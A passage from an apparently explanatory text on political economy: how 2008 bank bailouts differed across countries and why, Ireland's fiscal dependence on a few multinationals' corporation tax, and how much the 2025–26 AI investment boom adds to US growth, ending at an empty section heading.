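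A central bank can lend to a bank that is short of cash, and the Federal Reserve's swap lines supplied dollars for this purpose. But a loan does not make up for losses. Suppose a bank has lent £100, £98 of it from depositors and other lenders and £2, its capital, from shareholders. If borrowers default on £3, the bank has £97 in loans and owes £98.

A government can guarantee the bank's debts, which means promising to repay its lenders if the bank does not. The lenders then have no reason to withdraw their money, and the government pays nothing at first and can charge a fee. But the bank is still £1 short, and the government will have to pay that £1 if the loans do not recover.

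Alternatively, the government can inject capital by buying, say, £5 of new shares. The bank then has £102 and owes £98, so it can absorb another £4 of losses. The government has to pay at once, but it owns part of the bank and gains if the bank recovers. A guarantee works well for a sound bank that has lost its lenders' trust. If the bank is insolvent, a guarantee can commit the state to losses of unknown size, as happened in Ireland.

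### HSBC and Wells Fargo

The American and British governments both wanted healthy banks to take state capital alongside weak ones. If only weak banks took it, everyone would know that any bank accepting it was in trouble, and the state would own shares only in the banks most likely to lose money.

On 13 October Hank Paulson, the US Treasury secretary, called the heads of nine large banks to a meeting in Washington. They agreed to take $125 billion in total. JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo did not need the money. Paulson's talking points, which the Treasury later released, included a warning that regulators would make any reluctant bank take the capital. Richard Kovacevich, the chairman of Wells Fargo, objected but signed the same day.

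Britain had announced its own plan five days earlier. HSBC, Barclays and Standard Chartered refused state capital. Only RBS, HBOS and Lloyds TSB took it, and Lloyds was then buying HBOS.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First injection | $125 billion in nine banks | £37 billion in three banks |
| What the state bought | Preference shares paying 5%, rising to 9% after five years | Mostly ordinary shares, plus preference shares paying 12% |
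| Extra gain if shares rose | Warrants, which gave the state the right to buy shares later at the crisis price | None beyond the shares themselves |
| Chief executives | All stayed | Those of RBS and HBOS left |
| Estimated result by 2014 | Gain of $8–10 billion | Loss of about $14 billion on paper |

The estimates in the last row come from Culpepper, who points out that taxpayers did better from the American rescue, although it had the worse reputation. Culpepper and Reinke (2014), in *Structural power and bank bailouts*, trace the different designs to the banks' outside options, meaning what each bank would get if it refused the deal on offer. A healthy bank could refuse state capital and carry on as before, but it would have annoyed its regulators, who could make business harder for it in their own market for years. This mattered more to banks that did more of their business there. HSBC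 made only about 20 per cent of its profits in Britain, while JPMorgan earned more than 70 per cent of its revenue in the United States and Wells Fargo had 95 per cent of its loans there.

Suppose hostile regulators could cut a bank's domestic profits by 10 per cent. A bank that earns a fifth of its profits at home would lose 2 per cent of its total profits, while one that earns 95 per cent at home would lose 9.5 per cent. If taking state capital would cost shareholders 4 per cent, the international bank would refuse it and the domestic bank would accept.

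Culpepper and Reinke count HSBC's refusal as structural power that a firm used strategically. They argue that in the American case the government had the upper hand. Size does not explain the difference, although researchers often use it to measure an industry's structural power, on the assumption that a government defers to whatever its economy needs most. Wells Fargo gave way even though it mattered a great deal to the American economy. HSBC was also important to Britain, but it could refuse because it did not depend much on the country.

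### Price, legal powers and expertise

Wells Fargo and HSBC also received different offers. The American government charged 5 per cent on its preference shares, and the British government charged 12. Three weeks earlier, the investor Warren Buffett had obtained 10 per cent from Goldman Sachs, one of the nine American banks. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to supervise the rescue, calculated in 2009 that the Treasury had received shares and warrants worth about $78 for every $100 it put into the stronger institutions. The American terms were generous enough that a bank would need little persuading to accept them. In the example, both banks would accept if state capital cost shareholders 1 per cent of profits instead of 4.

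Price clearly mattered, but it was not Barclays' only concern. The bank raised money from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi, some of it at 14 per cent, when the government was offering capital at 12. It was evidently willing to pay more to avoid the conditions attached to state capital, which included limits on dividends. HSBC's refusal may also have contributed to the high British price, since a government dealing only with weak banks has more reason to charge for risk.

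Barclays is also a problem for Culpepper and Reinke's explanation. It did much more of its business in Britain than HSBC did, but it still turned the government down. It could turn to a rich investor abroad instead, an alternative that a researcher looking only at where Barclays made its profits would miss.

Differences in the law do not explain much. Neither government could legally force a solvent bank to sell it shares, but regulators in both countries could make a bank hold more capital. British regulators did so and let each bank decide where to find it. HSBC and Wells Fargo both had alternatives to state money. HSBC moved £750 million from the rest of the group into its British arm, and Wells Fargo raised $12.6 billion that November by selling new shares. But American regulators could do far more damage to Wells Fargo afterwards than British regulators could do to HSBC, and Culpepper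 and Reinke's argument depends on this difference.

The evidence that the Americans were better at dealing with bankers is mixed. Paulson had run Goldman Sachs before joining the government, but he initially planned to buy the banks' bad assets, and the British settled on injecting capital before the Americans did. Congress, not the Treasury, had insisted on warrants. According to Culpepper, British officials also recognised the advantages of including every large bank, but they could not get HSBC to agree.

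The outside option explains the refusals better than the profits. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo together paid the Treasury about $2.2 billion in dividends, and the Treasury sold their warrants for about $1.8 billion. This $4 billion is a large part of an estimated gain of $8–10 billion, though the government's borrowing costs may be counted differently in the two figures. But the biggest single profit came from Citigroup, the weakest of the large American banks. The Treasury exchanged its $25 billion of preference shares for ordinary shares and sold those for nearly $7 billion more than it had paid.

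The $4 billion was an 8 per cent return on the $50 billion invested in the two healthy banks. If HSBC had accepted £10 billion on similar terms, the British government would have earned about £0.8 billion, less than a tenth of its paper loss. Britain lost money mainly because it bought ordinary shares in RBS, whose price stayed low for years.

*Explaining Variations in Bailout Policies* (Barnes and Wilmarth, 2016) gives political influence a larger role. It cites research by Benjamin Blau and others, which found that financial firms received about $500 more in rescue money for every dollar they had spent on lobbying over the previous five years. Lobbying is unlikely to explain the first $125 billion, because the Treasury limited each bank to 3 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, up to $25 billion. It had more room to affect the money given to the hundreds of smaller banks that applied later,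 although a bank in trouble may both lobby more and need more help.

Barnes and Wilmarth also think lobbying and campaign contributions helped the American banks get mild terms. This is plausible and compatible with Culpepper and Reinke's account of which banks could refuse.

### Banks that failed to organise

Woll compared rescues in two pairs of countries with similar banking systems. Germany and France are large economies in which companies depend heavily on bank loans. Ireland and Denmark are small and open, and both had a housing boom that ended badly.

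| | Initial commitment (share of GDP) | Main arrangement | Net result for the state as of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 25% | Public rescue fund, with the state taking over failing banks | Loss of €16.6 billion (0.7% of GDP) |
| France | 18% | Joint lending company, and capital for all major banks | Gain of €2.4 billion (0.1%) |
| Ireland | 328% | Public guarantee, nationalisation and a state agency for bad loans | Loss of €35.7 billion (22.3%) |
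| Denmark | 256% | Industry fund with a state guarantee behind it | Gain of €0.7 billion (0.3%) |

The commitments are the most that each government promised, mainly in guarantees, not what it spent. Within each pair, the two governments made fairly similar promises but ended up with very different costs. Woll attributes the difference to whether the banks organised themselves and shared the cost, as they did in France and Denmark. In Germany and Ireland they did not, so the state had to pay.

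On this argument, an industry gets more from government when its members cannot act together, which reverses the usual view. Suppose a rescue costs 10, and a collapse would cost the banks 20 and everybody else 50. The banks and the government would each rather pay the 10 than allow a collapse, but each waits for the other to pay, as in a game of chicken. If ten banks have an association that can speak for them, the government can ask for 1 from each. Without one, nobody can agree to pay on their behalf, and each bank can hope that somebody else will. The government ends up paying because it has more to lose and runs out of time first.

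In France, a handful of large banks dominated banking, and their heads all worked in Paris. During the worst weeks they talked to each other and to regulators every day. They set up a company that borrowed with a state guarantee and lent to banks against collateral, and the major banks all accepted state capital. But in 2009 the healthier ones refused a second joint round.

Germany's commercial, savings and mutual banks belonged to separate associations and felt little obligation to each other. They contributed to some early rescues but became less willing as the costs grew. In October 2008 they reluctantly agreed to a national plan. Soon after, Josef Ackermann, the head of Deutsche Bank, said he would be ashamed to take public money, although he had taken part in the negotiations. Coordination collapsed, and the government took over failing banks on its own.

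Denmark created a guarantee fund in 1994 in response to the Nordic banking crisis, and the banks turned it into a private fund in 2007. The fund soon ran out, but it gave the government and the bankers' association a starting point for the 2008 rescue. Danish banks agreed to pay up to 35 billion kroner, about €4.7 billion, for a state guarantee and to cover losses. Irish banks, by contrast, approached their government alone or in pairs, never as an industry.

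Woll attributes the difference mainly to whether a country's leading banks were healthy enough to refuse help. Deutsche Bank was, but Danske Bank in Denmark and nearly all the big French banks needed help. Barnes and Wilmarth object that BNP Paribas was fairly strong yet helped design the French plan. They also point out that Deutsche Bank earned only 27 per cent of its income in Germany. They treat this as part of its political clout, but it is the same outside option that HSBC had. Because Deutsche Bank was both healthy and international, its refusal cannot show whether its health or its international business mattered more.

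Ireland is harder to fit into Woll's argument. All three of its main banks were desperate, so by her reasoning they should have cooperated. Barnes and Wilmarth think the banks were confident that a friendly government would pay. A simpler possibility is that they had very little to contribute. The state's bad-loan agency paid €31.8 billion for loans on which borrowers owed €74.4 billion, according to the official audit, the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Net cost of banking stabilisation measures*. The banks had lost €42.6 billion on these loans alone, and an association of insolvent banks could not have covered that amount by sharing it among its members.

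Irish banks also eventually paid €4.5 billion in fees for the state's guarantees, about as much as the Danish banks had agreed to pay. So the huge difference between the two countries' bills must have come mostly from the size of the losses and the decision to guarantee them. Net cost is therefore a poor measure of banks' power. A better measure would be the share of the losses that the banks' owners and lenders bore. Woll's argument is more convincing for Germany, where a large bank could have paid but chose not to.

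### Later estimates of the cost

The Irish auditor put the net cost of the rescue at €45.7 billion as of the end of 2021, €10 billion more than Woll's figure for 2011. Anglo Irish Bank and Irish Nationwide, the two most reckless lenders, accounted for €37.3 billion of that. The auditor's figure includes interest on the state's borrowing, minus the part returned to the state as central bank profits.

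Politicians tend to use more flattering figures. In April 2026 the minister Simon Harris said taxpayers were about €1.3 billion above break-even on the three surviving banks, as reported in The Star's *Ireland's bank bailout era draws to a close* (2026). That figure leaves out Anglo Irish and Irish Nationwide. RTÉ's *How much did the bank bailout cost taxpayers?* (2025) includes them and estimates that the state had not recovered about €32 billion of the €64.1 billion it provided, but it leaves out interest. The Irish Times' *Irish State is said to have 'broken even' on AIB* (2025) adjusts for inflation and calculates that the €29.4 billion put into the three survivors was worth about €38 billion in 2025 money.

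The state has since sold its shares in AIB, the largest survivor, for more than the auditor had assumed, but it has also kept paying interest on the debt, so the total cost is probably still above €40 billion. Ireland has not quite finished selling its banks. In April 2026 the Austrian bank Bawag agreed to buy PTSB, the smallest of the three, in a deal that would give the state €931 million for its stake (McAleer, *Will PTSB sale leave taxpayers in profit after bailing out the banks?*). By December the High Court had refused to approve the takeover because the minority shareholders had not voted separately (The Irish Times, *State's 'irrevocable' support for Bawag bid for PTSB 'would lapse'*, 2026).

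The British Treasury sold its last shares in RBS, by then called NatWest, in May 2025. It had recovered about £35 billion of the £45.5 billion it had put in. It made a small profit on Lloyds. The American Treasury eventually invested $204.9 billion in 707 banks through the programme that began with the nine, and got back $226.7 billion. Neither country's figures include the government's borrowing costs.

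The German and French results also worsened after 2011. Germany's rescue fund had lost more than €20 billion by the end of 2012, not counting what the states lost on their regional banks. France's Court of Audit estimated in 2013 that Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, had cost the French public sector €6.6 billion, more than the gain in Woll's comparison. Organising the banks may have saved France money in 2008, but it did not make the whole crisis profitable for taxpayers.

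### The value of an implicit guarantee

After 2008, lenders had good reason to expect governments to rescue large banks again. When the state has made no promise, this expectation is called an implicit guarantee. It saves a bank money because lenders who expect the state to repay them charge less interest. Economists can therefore estimate the guarantee's value from what the bank pays to borrow.

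A common way to estimate the value of a bank's implicit state guarantee uses credit ratings. Rating agencies publish one rating for a bank's own financial strength and a higher one that includes expected state support. Researchers look up how much less interest borrowers with the higher rating pay and multiply the difference in rates by the bank's uninsured debt. If a bank has £400 billion of uninsured debt and the difference is 0.5 percentage points, the guarantee saves it £2 billion a year.

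The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2014 used several methods to estimate that implicit guarantees were worth between $20 billion and $110 billion to large British banks in 2011–12. The range is wide partly because large banks may borrow cheaply for other reasons, such as having bonds that are easy to resell. Rating agencies can also misjudge what a government would do.

Even a precise estimate would not directly measure how much a state depends on a bank. As a rough approximation,

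reduction in interest rate = chance of failure × chance of rescue × share of the loan lost without a rescue.

If lenders see a 2 per cent chance each year that a bank will fail, a 75 per cent chance that the state would then rescue it, and a loss of 40 per cent if it did not, the prospect of rescue lowers the interest rate they will accept by 0.6 percentage points. If the bank's chance of failure falls to 1 per cent, the reduction shrinks to 0.3 points, even though the state is still just as likely to rescue the bank if it fails. A researcher who saw only the smaller reduction might conclude that the state had become less dependent on the bank. The same problem would arise with any company that lenders thought too important to fail, including the AI companies whose possible rescue Americans began to discuss in 2025.

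Still, this is one of the few anticipated reactions that researchers can observe before anything happens, because lenders commit money based on what they predict a future government will do.

### Tighter capital rules in Britain

Governments could reduce the need for rescues by making banks hold more capital, but the banks had successfully resisted this for decades. *Structural Power and the Politics of Bank Capital Regulation in the UK* (Bell and Hindmoor, 2017) reports that British banks' capital was around 30 per cent of total assets in the nineteenth century, 5.5 per cent in the late 1970s and 2.5 per cent just before the crisis. A bank with 2.5 per cent capital is insolvent if it loses 3 per cent of its assets.

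When regulators proposed higher requirements, the banks warned that they would have to lend less and that this would hold back the recovery. The Institute of International Finance, a lobby group for international banks, predicted in 2010 that an increase of two percentage points would destroy nine million jobs in the euro area, the United States and Japan by 2015. Ministers took such warnings seriously. George Osborne, who became chancellor that year, worried about regulators creating the "stability of the graveyard".

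From about 2011, officials at the Bank of England attacked the reasoning behind these warnings. Banks can lend their capital, although they had described it as money they had to set aside. For example, a bank might fund £100 of loans with £97.50 of borrowed money and £2.50 from shareholders. If it sells another £2.50 of shares and uses the money to repay debt, its capital doubles and it still has £100 of loans.

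The banks replied that shareholders demand a higher return than lenders, so loans would become more expensive. Bank of England officials answered that debt was so cheap partly because of the implicit guarantee. Shareholders also demanded a high return partly because a thin layer of capital made their shares risky, and they would accept a lower return if the layer were thicker.

The Bank's officials largely won. The Bank's new Financial Policy Committee, which began work in 2011, made British banks raise another £27 billion of capital in 2013 because the banks had understated the risk of their assets. The banks' highest-quality capital rose from 7 per cent of their risk-weighted assets (a total in which safer loans count for less) at the end of 2011 to more than 11 per cent by 2015, two percentage points above the international minimum due to take full effect in 2019. By 2015 the banks had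 stopped claiming that higher requirements would reduce lending.

Finance was still a large part of the British economy, and banks provided most of the money for business investment. Bell and Hindmoor conclude that the banks' structural power had shrunk because officials no longer believed their warnings and had an institution strong enough to act on that disbelief. This supports Hacker and Pierson's point that the constraint depends on how credible officials find the risk. It is also evidence that an industry's size alone does not determine its structural power.

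The public had also become furious with the banks, particularly after the 2012 scandal over their manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Bell and Hindmoor admit that they cannot easily separate the effect of this anger from that of officials' new ideas. The banks' warnings also had some basis. The economists Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek studied British banks before the crisis and found that a bank did lend less when its regulator raised its capital requirement. The officials were right that a bank could meet a higher ratio by selling shares instead of cutting its loans, but it may still choose to cut them, at least for a while.

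In December 2025 the Financial Policy Committee eased the demands on banks somewhat, lowering its benchmark for the capital the banking system needs from 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Both percentages use a broader definition of capital than the earlier figures.

HSBC and Standard Chartered had already won a concession on tax. Britain had introduced a levy on banks' balance sheets, which for British-based banks included their foreign business. The two banks complained and repeated their threats to move abroad. In 2015 Osborne cut the levy and added a tax on the profits that banks made in Britain. This shifted the burden from banks that operated mostly abroad to mainly domestic ones, as we would expect if being able to leave gives a bank bargaining power.

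## Ireland's tax revenue from a few multinational firms

When HSBC threatened to leave Britain, ministers could only guess what its departure would cost. The Irish government has better information about its biggest taxpayers, because the tax authority, Revenue, publishes the share of corporation tax (the tax on company profits) that comes from the ten largest payers.

### Three companies

Revenue's *Corporation Tax* (2026) puts receipts for 2025 at €32.9 billion, not counting money from a court case against Apple. That was almost a third of all tax revenue. Foreign-owned multinationals paid 87 per cent of the corporation tax, and the ten largest corporate groups paid 59 per cent. In 2008 the top ten paid 32 per cent, according to the Fiscal Council (2026), the independent body that monitors Ireland's budgets.

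Confidentiality rules stop Revenue from naming the companies, but new American accounting standards and European disclosure rules make many large firms publish what they pay in Ireland. The Fiscal Council's *Pre-Budget 2027 Statement* (2026) collects these figures. The drug company Eli Lilly paid about €5.8 billion in 2025, or 18 per cent of Irish corporation tax. Microsoft accounted for 17 per cent over two years. Apple paid $17.1 billion in the year to September 2025, but most of that was back tax from the court case, and its ordinary payment was probably around €3 billion.

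The Council estimates that three groups paid about 43 per cent of corporation tax in 2025 (Turner 2026, *Fiscal warning*), or about €14 billion.

| Payments | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporation tax from the three largest groups | All corporation tax | 43% |
| The same | Tax revenue as Revenue counts it | About 14% |
| The same | The statistics office's broader total of €137 billion | About 10% |
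| All taxes and social insurance from multinationals in three sectors | All taxes and social insurance | Almost 30% |

The €137 billion comes from The Irish Times' *State's total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026). The last row comes from The Irish Times' *Ireland's reliance on multinationals extends 'far beyond' corporation tax, warns watchdog* (2026). It covers many more firms and also counts taxes such as those on employees' pay, some of which the state would lose if the employers left.

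The three groups' share was 46 per cent in 2024, so by this measure Ireland became slightly less dependent on them in 2025. But total receipts grew by 17 per cent, and the three groups' payments rose from about €13 billion to €14 billion. A government that had spent the money would have had more revenue to replace at the end of 2025 than a year earlier.

Totals can also hide how unstable companies' payments are. The ten companies that paid most in 2022 paid €13.0 billion that year and €11.0 billion the next, a fall of 16 per cent. The public finances hardly suffered, because other companies paid more. The ten companies that paid most in 2025 paid €18.6 billion that year, up from €6.7 billion in 2021.

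### The budget without the excess

The finance ministry estimates how much corporation tax can be explained by activity in the domestic economy and treats the rest as a windfall, rather than trying to predict which companies will leave. For 2025 it put the windfall at €18.4 billion. This leaves €14.5 billion as ordinary revenue, or about 4 per cent of national income, on a measure that removes some of the distortions caused by multinationals. Actual receipts, including the windfall, were about 10 per cent of national income on the same measure.

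The calculation of the underlying balance is then a subtraction:

underlying balance = budget balance − excess corporation tax.

The Fiscal Council's August projections give these results, in billions of euros.

| Year | Budget balance | Excess corporation tax | Underlying balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | +11.5 | 18.4 | −6.9 |
| 2026 | +9.0 | 20.0 | −11.0 |
| 2027 | +8.4 | 21.3 | −12.9 |
| 2028 | +6.0 | 23.0 | −17.0 |
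| 2029 | +1.4 | 21.8 | −20.4 |
| 2030 | +5.6 | 26.7 | −21.1 |

By December the ministry had lowered its estimate of the 2026 excess to €18.8 billion, and the Council still expected an underlying deficit of almost €11 billion. In October 2025 the ministry had forecast an underlying deficit of €13.6 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Underlying State budget deficit expected to jump to almost €14bn next year* (2025).

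The Council uses the ministry's estimates of the excess, so their broad agreement does not confirm the figure. The benchmark for ordinary receipts is also a judgement. In an earlier analysis, described in Echo Live's *Corporate tax receipts make up €1 in every €4 collected*, the ministry thought only €4–6 billion of a year's corporation tax might be at risk. Receipts have grown a great deal since then, and most of the growth counts as excess.

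Nobody expects the whole excess to disappear in one year. In the Council's risk scenario, Ireland loses half of it, has a mild downturn and keeps increasing spending quickly. Under these conditions, public debt could become unsustainable. Losing half of the 2026 excess would by itself turn a surplus of about €8 billion into a deficit of about €1.5 billion. That estimate excludes the income tax and VAT that would be lost along with any jobs. But some of the excess could disappear without any job losses, if a firm recorded its profits elsewhere or one of its drugs sold badly.

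### The Apple case

In August 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, plus interest. The Commission enforces the European Union's state aid rules, which bar governments from giving selected companies an unfair advantage. It objected to two rulings, from 1991 and 2007, in which the Irish tax authority had approved how two Apple companies calculated their taxable profits.

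Both companies were registered in Ireland but not resident there for tax. The rulings let them assign most of their profits to "head offices" that had no staff or premises and were not subject to tax in any country. In 2011 one of them made a profit of about €16 billion, of which Ireland treated about €50 million as taxable. At the normal Irish rate of 12.5 per cent, tax on the full profit would have been €2 billion, but the company paid less than €10 million.

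Ireland did not want the money, and its finance minister, Michael Noonan, immediately said he would seek to appeal. Independent ministers in the minority government hesitated for a few days before agreeing, and parliament backed the appeal by 93 votes to 36. Apple also appealed.

The government still had to collect the tax while the case continued. It missed the Commission's deadline, and the Commission began court proceedings against it in 2017. By September 2018 Apple had paid €14.3 billion, including interest, into an account that neither side could spend from. The EU's General Court annulled the Commission's order in July 2020, ruling that the Commission had not proved that Apple received a special advantage. The Commission appealed, and on 10 September 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reinstated the order in a final ruling.

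According to Revenue's figures, the ruling added €10.9 billion to corporation tax receipts in 2024 and €1.7 billion in 2025. The government said it would use the proceeds for housing, water, electricity and transport.

Ireland spent eight years trying not to receive €13 billion, which makes it look afraid of its investors. Noonan's explanation partly supports this reading. He gave three reasons for appealing: to defend the integrity of the Irish tax system, "to provide tax certainty to business", and to stop the Commission from using state aid rules to intrude on national tax policy. The second reason is plainly about investment, since companies might take the bill as a sign of what they would pay in future.

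The expected cost of Ireland's appeal was also much less than €13 billion, because Apple would have fought the order anyway. Suppose Ireland's support raised Apple's chance of winning from 40 to 45 per cent. The expected cost was then 5 per cent of €13 billion, or €650 million. Foreign-owned firms were then paying roughly €6 billion a year in corporation tax. If accepting the order had permanently reduced that by 2 per cent, Ireland would have lost €120 million a year, and in under six years the losses would have exceeded the expected cost of appealing. A government that expected to lose in court had even more reason to appeal, since it could show investors its loyalty and still expect to receive the money.

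But Noonan's other two reasons were more than a pretext. The government maintained that its officials had applied Irish law correctly, and accepting the order would have meant admitting that they had given one company a private deal. The General Court's 2020 judgment suggests that the government's legal position was a serious one. EU members also have a veto over common tax rules, and a small country with a low tax rate has an interest in keeping that veto. The money was also less certain than it looked, because the Commission had said that other countries might claim some of the tax.

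The 36 members of parliament who voted against the appeal wanted the money. There is no comparable evidence that ministers would have wanted it if they had not feared disinvestment, and they may have believed all three of their reasons. So the case shows that investors' confidence mattered to the government, but not that it determined the decision to appeal.

Apple's behaviour gives some reason to think the fear was exaggerated. In the mid-2010s Ireland changed its law so that companies registered there could no longer be tax-resident nowhere. Apple reorganised and moved valuable intellectual property into Irish companies, which later paid far more tax than the old ones had. But Ireland had softened the change with generous deductions for the cost of buying such property, so Apple's response is weak evidence of what it would do if the government were strict.

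### Saving the windfall

In 2024 the government set up two savings funds for the extraordinary receipts. The Future Ireland Fund is meant to help cover the costs of an ageing population, and the Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund is mainly for public investment and climate policy. Saving a windfall reduces dependence because the state doesn't get used to spending it. If the money stops, the government can stop paying into the funds without cutting hospital spending.

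Ireland is saving less of its windfall than the size of its funds suggests. The government plans to transfer €71 billion to the funds between 2026 and 2030, but it forecasts surpluses of just under €28 billion, so it will have to borrow much of the rest. Suppose a government receives a windfall of 20 and spends 15 of it on permanent programmes. If it puts the remaining 5 in a fund and adds 10 of borrowed money, the fund is three times as large, but the government still needs the same 15 from the multinationals every year.

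The fund is still of some use because it would give the state cash in an emergency, and its investments may earn more than the debt costs. The Fiscal Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026) also projects that the state's net liabilities will fall from almost 50 per cent of national income in 2022 to about 10 per cent in 2030. Five public funds held €38 billion at the end of 2024. If all of it were available, which is doubtful, it would cover an annual gap of €11 billion for about three and a half years.

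But net spending has grown by almost 10 per cent a year since 2022, and much of the increase is permanent. The Council wants a legal limit on spending growth and a broader tax base. Broadening the base would mean asking voters to pay taxes that the multinationals now pay for them, which helps to explain why governments have been slow to do it.

### Whether the minimum tax drove firms away

For decades Irish governments of all parties defended the 12.5 per cent corporation tax rate as essential to attracting investment. But in October 2021 Ireland joined an international agreement on a minimum rate for large multinationals, after negotiators changed the wording from "at least 15 per cent" to "15 per cent". The new rate took effect in 2024. A large group with €1 billion of Irish profit now owes €150 million instead of €125 million.

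Like the American payroll tax of 1935, the agreement removed much of the gain from moving. If a group shifted its profits to a country with no tax, its home government could collect the 15 per cent instead. In January 2026 the countries involved exempted American-owned groups from this part of the agreement, though not from top-up taxes like Ireland's own. An American company could therefore save by leaving Ireland for a tax haven, but only 2.4 percentage points, because the United States would still tax the profits at about 12.6 per cent.

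So far there is no sign of an exodus. The ministry expected the reform to raise €3.2 billion in 2026, and corporation tax reached €10.8 billion in November, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026). The figure for November 2025 was €10.0 billion. Monthly figures can mislead, however. September's receipts jumped from €1.8 billion to €4.9 billion, but McNally's *Corporation tax receipts jump to €4.9bn in September as multinationals pay early* (2026) explains that companies had paid early and that the ministry lowered its near-term forecast.

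High receipts are also weak evidence that no companies left. If ten companies moved out while Eli Lilly had an excellent year, revenue could still rise. Finance Dublin, a trade publication, finds no dramatic departure but notes that taxpayer confidentiality hides individual exits and cutbacks. The Irish figures would also not show a factory that a company chose to build in Singapore rather than Ireland.

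The reform suggests that the old rate was less essential than ministers had said, at least when other countries raised theirs too. The Fiscal Council notes that past international tax changes increased Irish receipts significantly, and warns that future ones could reverse some of the gains.

### What a revenue share leaves out

A revenue share measures how much a government would have to replace if a group of taxpayers stopped paying, but not how likely they are to stop or whether the government has changed any policy to keep them. Suppose two states each get 14 per cent of their tax from three companies, but the first state's companies run copper mines and cannot move the ore, while the second's hold patents that they can transfer to a subsidiary abroad. The second government has more reason to worry about its tax rate.

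The US government, rather than the companies, may decide whether production stays in Ireland. President Trump has pressed American drug and technology firms to bring production home, so Ireland could lose revenue because of US policy, however well it treats Eli Lilly. In Strange's terms, the US government holds some of the power over Ireland's budget because it sets rules for companies that pay tax there.

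California's revenue can fall sharply without any company moving. The state relies heavily on income tax from high earners, many of whom receive part of their pay in shares, and it taxes gains on shares as ordinary income. In November 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's non-partisan budget adviser, attributed a surge in income tax receipts to enthusiasm about AI, which had pushed up share prices and technology workers' pay. It still forecast a shortfall of almost $18 billion for 2026–27, partly because the state constitution directs much of any extra revenue to schools and reserves. The Office also reduced its revenue forecast because it thought the stock market was probably overheated. The governor's budget two months later made no such reduction and put the shortfall at $2.9 billion.

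Irish ministers can at least ask Apple what it plans to do, whereas California's budget depends on how millions of investors value AI companies, and none of them can guarantee the governor what those valuations will be.

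## The American AI investment boom of 2025 and 2026

Some American politicians say that the whole national economy, not only California's budget, depends on AI companies and their spending. If this is true, and officials avoid regulating AI for fear of a slump, the owners of AI companies have the privileged position that Lindblom described.

### What the largest companies spend

Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet (the owner of Google) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total is up to $740 billion, much of it for data centres and their chips. Tom's Hardware put the four companies' spending in 2025 at about $410 billion.

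By late October 2026, these companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total covers buildings, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

These commitments weaken the companies' position in one respect. A company that has signed a 30-year lease cannot easily withdraw when the government passes a new rule, so the government can regulate existing data centres more freely than planned ones. Competition also limits the companies, because if Microsoft held back investment over a safety rule, Google might take its customers. But only a few boards make these decisions, whereas Lindblom had thousands of firms in mind. Those few boards can tell an official how they would respond to a rule, which makes a deliberate threat easier.

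### Why estimates of AI's contribution differ

Estimates of how much AI adds to American growth range from almost nothing to three quarters of the total. The highest comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026. He wrote in May that AI had accounted for 75 per cent of first-quarter growth (Fortune, 2026). PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) gives a lower share. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo puts the contribution of AI-related investment at about 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, finds a contribution of only about 0.4 points in the capital spending data.

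The main reason for the differences is imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what a country produces. When an American company buys a Taiwanese chip, statisticians add the purchase to investment and then subtract it as an import, because nobody in America made the chip. A gross estimate includes only the investment. A net estimate also subtracts the imports:

net contribution = (rise in AI investment − rise in AI-related imports) / GDP.

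Suppose, only for illustration, that the four companies do all their spending in the United States, where GDP is about $31 trillion, and that 60 per cent of any change in that spending goes on imported equipment.

| Their spending | Change in investment ($ billion) | Change in imports ($ billion) | Change in GDP ($ billion) | Net effect on growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from $410 billion to $740 billion | +330 | +198 | +132 | +0.4 |
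| Stays at $740 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls back to $410 billion | −330 | −198 | −132 | −0.4 |

The gross contribution in the first row is 1.1 points, more than twice the net one. If 90 per cent of the extra money went on imports, the net contribution would be only 0.1 points. The actual figure may be that low. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers and chips in the third quarter of 2026, and finds that the two contributions nearly cancel out. His comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs people in America, so the full net contribution is probably somewhat higher.

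As the second row of the table shows, companies stop contributing to growth once they stop increasing their spending, even if they don't cut it. This matters for Lindblom's argument because companies will stop increasing their spending sooner or later, whatever the government's policy.

Giving AI's contribution as a share of growth adds to the confusion, because the share depends on how fast the rest of the economy is growing. A contribution of 1.1 percentage points is more than half of 2 per cent growth but less than a third of 3.4 per cent, the annual rate for the third quarter in Wiseman (2026), *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. A small industry can also account for much of a year's growth. One that makes up 3 per cent of the economy and expands by a third adds one percentage point to growth.

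Without AI, some of this growth would have happened elsewhere in the economy. Investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter, while housing investment fell by 3.3 per cent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, writes that data centres squeezed out home building, although high mortgage rates also hurt it. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, says that businesses in several regions cannot find construction workers. If AI companies built less, some construction workers would build something else.

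### What a collapse would cost

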